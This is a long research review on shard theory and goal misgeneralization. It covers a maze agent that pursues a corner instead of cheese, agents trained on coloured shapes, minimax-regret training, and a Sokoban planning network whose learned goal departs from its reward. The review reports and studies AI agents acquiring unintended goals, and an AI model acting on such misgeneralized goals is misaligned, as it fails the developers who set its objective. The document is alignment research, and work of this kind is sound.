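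The strong effect of the distance between cheese and corner supports this claim. But many theories of learning would predict that a network behaves more as it did in training when its situation is more like training. Shard theory also doesn't specify how to measure this similarity, so researchers have to choose which features to compare.

The last claim on Turner's list is that the way an agent was rewarded can be used to predict which goals it will form. A reader tested this by asking what would happen if the cheese were sometimes in the top-right region during training and sometimes in the bottom-right. Turner's first thought was that a mouse that missed the cheese would end up far to the right, either high or low in the maze. He didn't know which shards would take it there. He leaned towards a general tendency to go right, but thought the network might instead learn separate tendencies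 for the two corners, or something else. The existing maze networks can't settle the question because they were all trained with cheese around a single corner.

### The registered predictions

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted shortly before the March results came out, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) asked readers to forecast them. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches. He later explained that the list of questions included some the team could not answer, so that readers couldn't guess what it had found.

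Turner said the team would publish its members' predictions in a later review. The March post reports only a few of them. Turner correctly predicted that the mouse would go to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right region in others. Turner also predicted that the mouse would search harder for cheese once it reached that region, which was at best partly right.

His most distinctive prediction was that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for the number of steps. The only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began was a test of this prediction. The March post presented the effect as a success for shard theory, but the replication failed, and the prediction still lacks good confirmation.

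The team's clearest wrong prediction was that the mouse would be more likely to choose the cheese at a fork near the top-right region. The March regression showed an effect with the opposite sign, but Grietzer later dismissed that result as a statistical artefact, so it isn't strong evidence against shard theory. However, the later analysis didn't show the predicted effect either.

In the questionnaire, Turner asked about each of these factors separately, assuming the others on the list stayed the same. The table compares what the team's reasoning implied with one outside forecaster's answers.

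| The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when... | Team's reasoning | Forecaster's credence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cheese is close to the fork in a straight line | Yes | 70% | Weak evidence for it |
| the cheese is few steps from the fork | Yes | 73% | Confirmed |
| the cheese is close to the corner in a straight line | Yes | 90% | Confirmed, the strongest effect |
| the fork is close to the top-right region in a straight line | Yes | 40% | Not confirmed, opposite sign in March |

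The forecaster favoured the correct answer on all four questions, including the one the team got wrong. Four answers are too few to show that the forecaster's reasoning was better than shard theory, especially since 40 per cent is close to even odds.

Other forecasters described the mouse's behaviour in words. One expected it to go to the cheese if the maze was small or the cheese was in the top-right quarter, and to do so less often the farther the cheese was from the training region, which was close to what the team found. Two others expected a fairly sharp limit on the distance at which the mouse would pursue cheese, but Grietzer found no such threshold. Another expected the mouse to get stuck in an "awkward nash equilibrium" between the top-right region and the cheese. Some runs do end partway up the right-hand side, but nobody has shown that opposing pulls toward the region and the cheese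 cause this.

Four people gave probabilities for whether the network had a single objective, several goals or something stranger. One favoured a single objective, at 80 per cent, while the other three gave it 10 per cent or less. Of those three, one favoured several goals, at 60 per cent, and two favoured something stranger, at 70 and 99 per cent. The team eventually decided on several goals, but the options overlap too much to score the predictions fairly. A network whose goals are "richer" than cheese and corner, as the March post puts it, could also count as something stranger.

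Forecasters also estimated the probability that the team would conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Most estimates were between 60 and 85 per cent, and the team reached roughly this conclusion. One forecaster refused to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want", because the question was about the team's judgement as well as the network.

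The predictions about editing were easier to check. Three forecasters gave probabilities of 70, 66 and 50 per cent that the team could make the mouse reach the cheese 90 per cent less often without greatly reducing its trips to the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector appears to have achieved this. It reduced the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the fork by about 96 per cent, though this does not measure how often the mouse reached the cheese.

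Forecasters were more doubtful about retargeting. They gave probabilities between 1 and 40 per cent that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places in at least three quarters of mazes by editing at most 0.01 per cent of the activations. In the layer the team edited, that is about three activations. Changing one often worked, but the team didn't report the share of mazes in which it worked for a range of places, so we can't say whose forecasts were closer.

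### Whether the predictions required shard theory

Several forecasters reached similar conclusions without mentioning shards. One reasoned that the simplest algorithm would be to go right in general and head for the cheese when it was near. The corner's position in the picture changes with the size of the maze, but convolutions respond to cheese the same way everywhere, so a rule for finding nearby cheese should be easy to learn. This forecaster also expected straight-line distance to matter more than the number of steps. Someone can thus predict both the mixture of two tendencies and the straight-line effect by considering the network's design and looking for the simplest solution.

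However, this forecaster had talked to the team about its results and admitted that this might have influenced the answers. The others weren't an ideal comparison group either, because they were answering a post with shard theory in its title, and one of the options described goals in the theory's own terms. A fairer test would have given a plain description of the training to people who had never heard of the theory.

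Mini and colleagues contrast their findings with "classic" reasoning about reinforcement learning, in which the cheese's value should depend only on the number of steps needed to reach it. This comparison is useful for an agent that plans perfectly to maximise discounted reward, but less so for judging shard theory against what researchers expected, because most of the forecasters who gave figures already doubted that the network had a single objective.

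A commenter on the questionnaire recommended writing down what one would expect if an assumption were true and if it were false. Otherwise, someone whose prediction turns out wrong can easily explain it away and keep the assumption. For example, the team's informal reasoning about similarity to training predicted the wrong sign for one factor, but the team hadn't said in advance what the opposite sign would mean for the theory.

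### The lack of a definition

Victoria Krakovna raised a more basic objection in her exchange with Turner about training-compatible goals. She wrote that she understood what kind of object a utility function is, but not whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in certain contexts, or something else. She found shard theory promising but thought she wouldn't be able to apply it until a paper stated its definitions and claims precisely.

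Whether a shard is a policy or a utility function limited to certain contexts affects what evidence researchers would look for in the maze network. If it is a policy, the corner shard could be a tendency to move up and right along open corridors, with no representation of the corner. If it is a utility function, the network should in some way rank places by how close they are to the corner. A later comment in the same exchange noted that the theory's informal descriptions don't rule out treating shards as small agents with their own utility functions, although shard theorists usually distinguish their view from that one.

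Turner replied that his hypothesis was informal, but that others could still check the predictions he drew from it. People don't need to agree on what a shard is to observe whether the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right region. He accepted that the theory as a whole needed to be more precise. He had started the maze project partly for that reason, and he thought it had brought him closer to defining a shard in terms of a network's internal workings.

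This reply is only partly convincing. A correct prediction shows that Turner's intuitions were good, but it supports the theory only if other people can see why the theory implies it. When he guessed what would happen with two cheese regions, he chose between several sets of shards that all seemed compatible with the theory. A definition would have to rule out more of these sets.

Grietzer came closer to one by describing the network's decisions as coalitions of heuristic parts whose voting power depends on the context. The formula for shard strengths above is a simple version of this idea. It would become a testable theory if someone specified how training determines each shard's strength and then predicted the strengths in new mazes without fitting them to the mouse's choices.

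*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) may help to organise the question. It borrows a distinction from linguistics and logic, and proposes separating the syntax of goal representations (roughly, their form) from their semantics (what they mean). In the maze agent, the positive patch in channel 55 would be part of a representation's form, and the cheese's location would be what it represents. Krakovna's question is mostly about form, but the maze experiments provide more evidence about meaning. They show that certain activations represent the cheese's position, but not what kind of structure turns that position into a preference.

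### Whether better agents would still have shards

The reader who expected a single goal to describe agents better as they improved also suggested how this might happen. With enough size and training, a network might learn an explicit path-finding algorithm, like those in navigation software, and its performance might then jump.

Turner replied that the network already had more capacity than its task required. He thought a network of this design was very unlikely to learn an explicit search algorithm, because convolutional layers are poorly suited to one. This is a good answer to the claim that the network was too small, but it doesn't address the claim that a different design or a wider range of training mazes would produce a more unified agent.

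When developers train a system on more kinds of tasks, fewer features of those tasks coincide perfectly with reward. Tendencies that merely accompany reward will then sometimes reduce it, and training should weaken them. If the cheese had been anywhere in the maze during training, for example, a pull towards the corner would have led the mouse away from the cheese in many episodes. Shard theorists can accept this, since their theory also says that reward shapes which tendencies survive. It is unclear how much variety training would need before one goal dominated.

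The reader who proposed testing DreamerV3 gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the cheese in more than 99 per cent of test mazes. Turner found the experiment interesting but said its outcome wouldn't matter much for applying shard theory to language models. He argued that the most capable systems often use PPO or something similar, and that much of their improvement comes from more data and more parameters. By the same reasoning, the existing maze results are weak evidence about whether language models have shards.

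### Training an AI to value diamonds

Turner once sketched a way to train an advanced AI system to value diamonds, a simple stand-in for whatever the developers want it to value. Developers would reward the system in situations involving diamonds, so that it formed a diamond shard that would survive as it became more intelligent.

One critic argued that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To become generally capable, the system would also need tasks that require thinking, and the rewards for these would strengthen other tendencies, such as wanting to understand the world or to use memory efficiently. Even the tendencies related to diamonds might lead the system to value the wrong thing, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than there being more of them.

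The critic worried mainly about what happens when such a system becomes able to reflect on its shards and resolve conflicts between them. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, but the stronger feeling won't necessarily survive reflection. Similarly, a strong diamond shard might not survive, or might survive as something the developers didn't intend. The critic thought Turner had said almost nothing about this in the proposal, beyond expecting the system to notice that it has shards.

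Shard theory's partial answer is that shards which plan ahead tend to gain control, but this doesn't ensure that the diamond shard will be among them. Turner has said he doesn't ignore the question of how a rational agent emerges from shards, and he cites the diamond proposal as one place he discusses how shards might converge on a utility function. The critic had read that proposal and found its treatment of reflection inadequate, so the disagreement remains.

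Pope has a different reason for accepting some imprecision. On AXRP, he said that a photograph of a painting copies its colours more accurately than a repainting does, but a person who repaints it may also reproduce things the photographer never thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. Since nobody can fully specify human values, he argued, AI systems should as far as possible acquire their values through the same process as people. The critic was judging Turner's proposal against the deliberately narrow problem of building a system that definitely maximises one simple thing. A method could fail that test and still produce a system with broadly humane values, but only if training an AI resembles human learning closely enough.

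The maze agent supports one part of the critique. Its training rewarded only reaching cheese, but it also developed a tendency to move towards the place where the cheese used to be, much as a system trained on diamonds might come to value being near them. Shard theorists also expect such side effects. The network can't reflect on its own tendencies, so it offers no evidence about which tendencies a more intelligent agent would keep.

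## Other trained agents with competing goals

Almost all the evidence so far comes from one network, trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Its mixture of goals might be a quirk, because a network's behavior outside its training can depend on chance factors, such as the random initial values of its parameters. The first networks to check are the others in the series that Langosco and colleagues trained, which differ only in the size of the region where cheese appeared during training.

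### The rest of the series

Mini and colleagues left out the networks with n = 1 and n = 2, which ignore cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares and so show no mixture there. They fitted the regression on C, S and L to each of the other thirteen networks.

| Distance | Weights across the 13 networks | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line (C) | −2.29 to −1.21 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
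| Decision square to cheese, steps (S) | −1.61 to −0.28 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line (L) | −0.75 to +0.15 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

In all thirteen networks, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner. The largest weight is for n = 13, and the weight for n = 15 is still −1.73, so the effect doesn't fade steadily as the training region grows. The weights don't measure how often each mouse misses the cheese. The n = 15 mouse seems to find it in more than 95 per cent of random mazes, so its weights probably reflect a few dozen failures at most.

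The samples are small, about 550 mazes for each network compared with 5,239 in the main analysis. The n = 5 network appears in both analyses, which gives an idea of the noise. Its weights for S and L were −0.577 and −0.516 in the large sample but −0.348 and −0.745 in the small one, so their order changed.

A rough calculation from the overlap between the distances in the main analysis gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the weights of S and L in a sample of this size, and about 0.12 for C. The thirteen weights for L average −0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so noise could explain most of the differences between the networks, including the three zeros and the one positive weight. All thirteen networks might share a weak straight-line effect. But L could also have a negative weight because the effect of steps isn't linear, in which case L would make up for the poor fit. The corner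 effect doesn't have this problem and is the only one of the three well above the noise in every network.

So the mixture of goals isn't limited to one training run. But these networks share a design and a training method, and all were trained with the cheese in the same corner. Turner has suggested looking inside networks trained with small and large n to see whether they work differently or change abruptly at some size, but nobody seems to have done this.

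### Cheese in an empty maze

A 2024 follow-up tested, without a regression, how closeness affects the n = 5 network. The experimenter removed all the walls from a 15 × 15 maze and compared the mouse's preferred moves with and without cheese. If shard theory is right that goals become active only in certain situations, the cheese should change the mouse's moves in part of the maze but not elsewhere.

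When the cheese was in a corner or near the centre, the mouse's preferred moves changed markedly near the cheese and hardly at all far away. More surprisingly, in the maze without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred to go towards the upper right only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the maze, its preferences seemed arbitrary. A mouse with a simple goal of reaching the top-right corner should have headed there from everywhere.

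The experimenter then used probes, simple statistical models that try to read a piece of information from a layer's activations. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether the maze contained cheese at nearly every layer tested, and were still right 90 per cent of the time when applied to the action probabilities. The experimenter had wrongly expected late layers to lose information about distant cheese, perhaps abruptly at the layer where the network "decides" whether to pursue it. In the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough to detect cheese. Probes could also easily read the distance between mouse and cheese from 10,000 activations in that layer, and could estimate it well from a few activations one large block later.

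Distance did affect how much the activations changed when the experimenter added the cheese. Early layers changed by about the same amount wherever the mouse stood. From the third large block onwards, the change was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly disappeared once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. Distance had the strongest effect in the layer just before the outputs. The network therefore seems to detect the cheese wherever it is but to use that information mainly when the cheese is near, as one would expect if the eleven channels record a position and later layers determine how much it matters.

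There are several reasons for caution. A probe can find information that the network never uses, and the layer before the outputs also feeds the reward estimate, so some of the change there may be unrelated to the choice of move. Empty mazes are also unlike anything in training. In ordinary mazes the mouse often turns towards cheese much more than four squares away, so the radius may be specific to empty mazes. Without walls, the straight-line distance and the number of steps are nearly the same, so the experiment can't show which matters.

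### Agents trained on coloured shapes

In the cheese mazes, training left it unclear whether the goal was an object or a place. Brown and Young put their objects at random positions, so position did not predict reward, and made it ambiguous which of the object's features defined the goal. An agent that learns to reach red crosses could later pursue red things, crosses, or only red crosses, since each goal would have earned full reward in training.

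Brown and Young's mazes are 8 × 8 grids in which each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal object, loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and has 200 steps. Three colours and four shapes give twelve possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal for three million steps with PPO, then trained eight copies of each agent for another three million steps, each copy on a different red or black goal. They left out blue in the second stage because a network that receives red and blue as separate inputs should treat them alike. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, 108 in all.

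For the test, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They put each pair into 100 mazes, so each agent played 27,600 test episodes. In each episode, they recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

Brown and Young then checked whether one score per object could summarise an agent's choices. If v(A) and v(B) are the scores of two objects, the agent should choose A over B with probability

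P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))))

This requires more than a consistent order of preference. If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, it has to choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In 89.73 per cent of those remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, where guessing would be right half the time. This figure leaves out near-ties and averages over 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

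### What the agents came to prefer

Brown and Young averaged the scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. Shape tended to outweigh colour, which matches earlier work on convolutional networks, but the balance depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a slight preference for diamonds.

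Preferences from the first stage usually survived the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer crosses, but it still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought it any reward for three million steps. Across all two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents that had never trained on them. Agents that had trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object.

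An existing preference could also limit how strongly an agent learned a new one. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew, but it did not come to value crosses nearly as much as an agent trained on red crosses alone did. Going for red already led it to the new goal, so training did little to strengthen its preference for crosses. The order of the stages therefore mattered when two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

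### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

Let φ be a list of ten zeros and ones that records which colour and shape an object has, and w the list of ten numbers, which they call latent variables. The value of the object is

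v(φ) = φ · S w

where S is a table of numbers that describes how noticeable each feature is and how easily the agent confuses it with others. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). For each stage of training, the model changes w in small steps that increase

J = p + τ · h(p), with h(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The first term stands for reward. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The steps have no further effect once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fit gives τ = 0.698, so this happens at a value of 1.43, where the agent has an 81 per cent chance of reaching the goal. The second stage starts with the final w from the first stage.

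If each stage runs until it settles, and no worthless object is present, the effect of training on a goal φ on the value of any object φ′ is

v_new(φ′) = v_old(φ′) + [1/τ − v_old(φ)] · K(φ′, φ) / K(φ, φ)

K(φ′, φ) = φ′ · SSᵀφ measures how similar two objects appear to the agent. The bracket is how far the goal's value still falls short. Training therefore stops adding value once the goal is attractive enough, whichever features made it attractive. As it adds value to the goal, it also adds value to other objects according to their similarity to the goal.

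The following table applies this formula to red crosses and red diamonds, using the similarities Brown and Young fitted. For simplicity, every value starts at zero, whereas in their simulations the values start slightly below zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
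| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An object's value is the sum of the values of its two features, so the last goal always ends up at 1.43. The formula reproduces the patterns in the agents. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the second stage has to add only 0.83. Crosses end up with 0.36 instead of 0.97, and diamonds keep almost all of their value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later comes on with the light. Brown and Young took inspiration partly from a classic model of such learning.

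The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young measured its error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match). The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Fitting scores separately to each agent's choices took 7,152 numbers and gave an error of 0.092. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse, at 0.204, but one that used both stages and ignored their order reached 0.153, so order seems to matter much less than which goals an agent trained on. The model still predicted the two-stage agents fairly well when it was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, with an error of 0.185.

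### Several values and one ranking

These results are good evidence that trained agents can value several things at once. An agent trained on red crosses usually ended up valuing both features to different degrees, even though wanting only crosses would have earned full reward. The results also count against the idea that an agent learns the simplest goal that fits its latest training, because agents with the same final stage had different preferences depending on their earlier training. Someone who believes in a bias towards simplicity could reply that three million steps were too few for old values to disappear. Brown and Young think that much longer training might make those values less important.

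On the other hand, the agent's values together look a lot like a single goal. If one score per object predicts nearly nine in ten of the agent's choices, it behaves approximately as if it had a utility function with a bit of randomness. Its liking for red and its liking for crosses both count toward an object's score at once, and that score stays roughly the same whatever the object is paired with. A shard theorist could call the two likings shards, but then shards can be components of a utility function, and their existence isn't evidence against one.

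However, the test wasn't designed to reveal whether preferences depend on the situation, as they did in the cheese mazes. Brown and Young averaged each choice over 100 mazes with the objects at random positions. If an agent preferred red things when they were close and crosses when they were far away, the average would hide this, and the scores could still predict most pairs. One could sort the same episodes by distance and fit the scores again. If the agent's preference changed with distance more than the extra steps could explain, one score per object would no longer be enough.

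Each of these agents also comes from a single training run, and all of them have the same design. The large number of agents makes the general patterns fairly reliable, but any one agent's preferences may be partly due to chance.

### Choosing the training mazes by regret

The blue diamond agent kept its old preferences because its second stage of training never punished them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has figures on how much training against an unwanted goal is enough, for an agent much like the cheese-seeking mouse in a game called Cheese in the Corner. The mazes are 13 × 13 grids with randomly placed walls. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner. In the rest it can be anywhere, so an agent that goes to the corner usually misses it. The researchers call these distinguishing levels, and they varied the share of them, α, from 1 in 100,000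 to 1 in 10.

If 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always goes to the corner earns on average at most 0.01 less than the best possible agent. Training that only maximises average reward may therefore leave the corner goal in place.

The alternative is to minimise the worst regret, where the regret of a policy π on a level θ is its shortfall from the best possible reward:

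G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected discounted reward. An imaginary adversary picks the mix of levels with the highest regret, and training looks for the policy that minimises it. Against an agent that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, however rare they were to begin with. If training brings the worst possible regret to within ε of zero, the agent can't lose more than ε on any mix of levels, including the ones it meets after training.

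Real methods have to approximate the adversary. The simpler of the two in the study stores levels with high estimated regret, trains the agent on them, and occasionally samples new levels as candidates for the store. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the changed levels if the agent does badly on them. In the main experiments these changes never moved the cheese, so they could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones but couldn't turn any other level into one.

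Both methods need an estimate of the best possible reward on a level. One estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum from the shortest path to the cheese.

With ordinary training on random levels, the agent still pursued the corner unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when the share was 1 per cent. ACCEL with the true maximum did so at every positive share the researchers tried, down to 1 level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, all the methods failed except a version of ACCEL that was allowed to move the cheese.

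In another game, the agent needs keys to open chests and may come to collect keys for their own sake. There, however, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the maximum score on a level from the agent's own record. If the agent has never done well on a level, there seems to be little to gain from it, so the adversary doesn't pick the levels it should.

The agents between the two extremes are the most relevant to coexisting goals. The researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square the same. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, or the training method improved, the agent reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents therefore found the cheese in some places and missed it in others, as the n = 5 network does. The map of these results shows only reward, for one training run per method,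 and not where the mouse went when it missed. But agents given ordinary training with a low share of distinguishing levels did well at reaching the corner on distinguishing levels in general, so the mouse probably went to the corner in many of the misses.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the strict version of the simplicity argument, in which reward comes first and simplicity only breaks ties. When 1 per cent of training levels distinguished the two goals, only "go to the cheese" fitted all of training, yet ordinary training still produced an agent that mostly went to the corner. This makes more sense if training trades a little reward for a policy that is easier to learn, or if it stops making progress once the remaining losses are rare. Shard theory is also consistent with the result, but doesn't predict that the threshold should be near 10 per cent rather than 1 or 0.1.

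The study also shows that a developer can remove much of the conflict with levels that separate the goals and a reward that is correct in those levels. The researchers assume the developer has both, and both are easy to provide for the cheese maze. For an AI system that does open-ended work, someone would have to find situations in which a good goal and a bad one lead to different behaviour, without knowing in advance what the bad goal is.

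### An agent that plans

All the agents so far choose their moves in a single pass from picture to action. A more capable agent might plan first, and planning might force it to settle on one goal. The network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, is useful for testing this because researchers understand much of how it plans.

Like the maze network, the Sokoban network consists mostly of convolutions, but it also has a memory. For every move, it runs three layers three times and carries the results to the next move. Turner had argued that convolutional layers are poorly suited to explicit search. The Sokoban network suggests that this holds mainly for networks that use each layer once. Repeating the layers lets information travel across the board a few squares at a time, and reinforcement learning alone produced something close to a search.

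The network searches for paths using what the researchers call path channels, where high activity on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction. It first marks a few squares next to each box and each target, then extends these marks forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it. If two complete paths lead from the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with slightly stronger activity soon takes over.

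The researchers tested this account by altering the network. When they erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent, while doing so to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. When they cut the connections through which two equally good paths suppressed each other, both paths stayed active. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they trained independently.

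The researchers describe this network as a mesa-optimizer, which means a trained system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning. They also found that its goal doesn't quite match its reward. The reward fell by 0.1 for every step during training, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths only because shorter paths join up sooner and then suppress the others. The researchers used this to make it take the longer one. The preference for short paths therefore comes from how the network searches, not from how it evaluates plans.

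Sokoban gave the network no reason to learn a goal that competed with the marked squares, so the study can't show directly what a planning agent would do with two goals. If someone trained the same design on puzzles where the targets were always near one corner, the network might learn to start paths from the corner as well as from the targets. In a puzzle with a target far from the corner, two plans would then compete for the same box, and the network would tend to follow whichever joined up first. The choice would still depend on the layout, as it does in the cheese maze, but it should depend on the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance, because paths can't grow through walls.

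Planning would probably make such an agent more consistent within an episode. Once one path had suppressed the other, the network's memory would help it stick to that path. The mouse in the cheese maze, by contrast, has to choose again at every step and sometimes gets stuck partway. The planning agent would look more single-minded in each puzzle, but it could pursue a different goal in the next.
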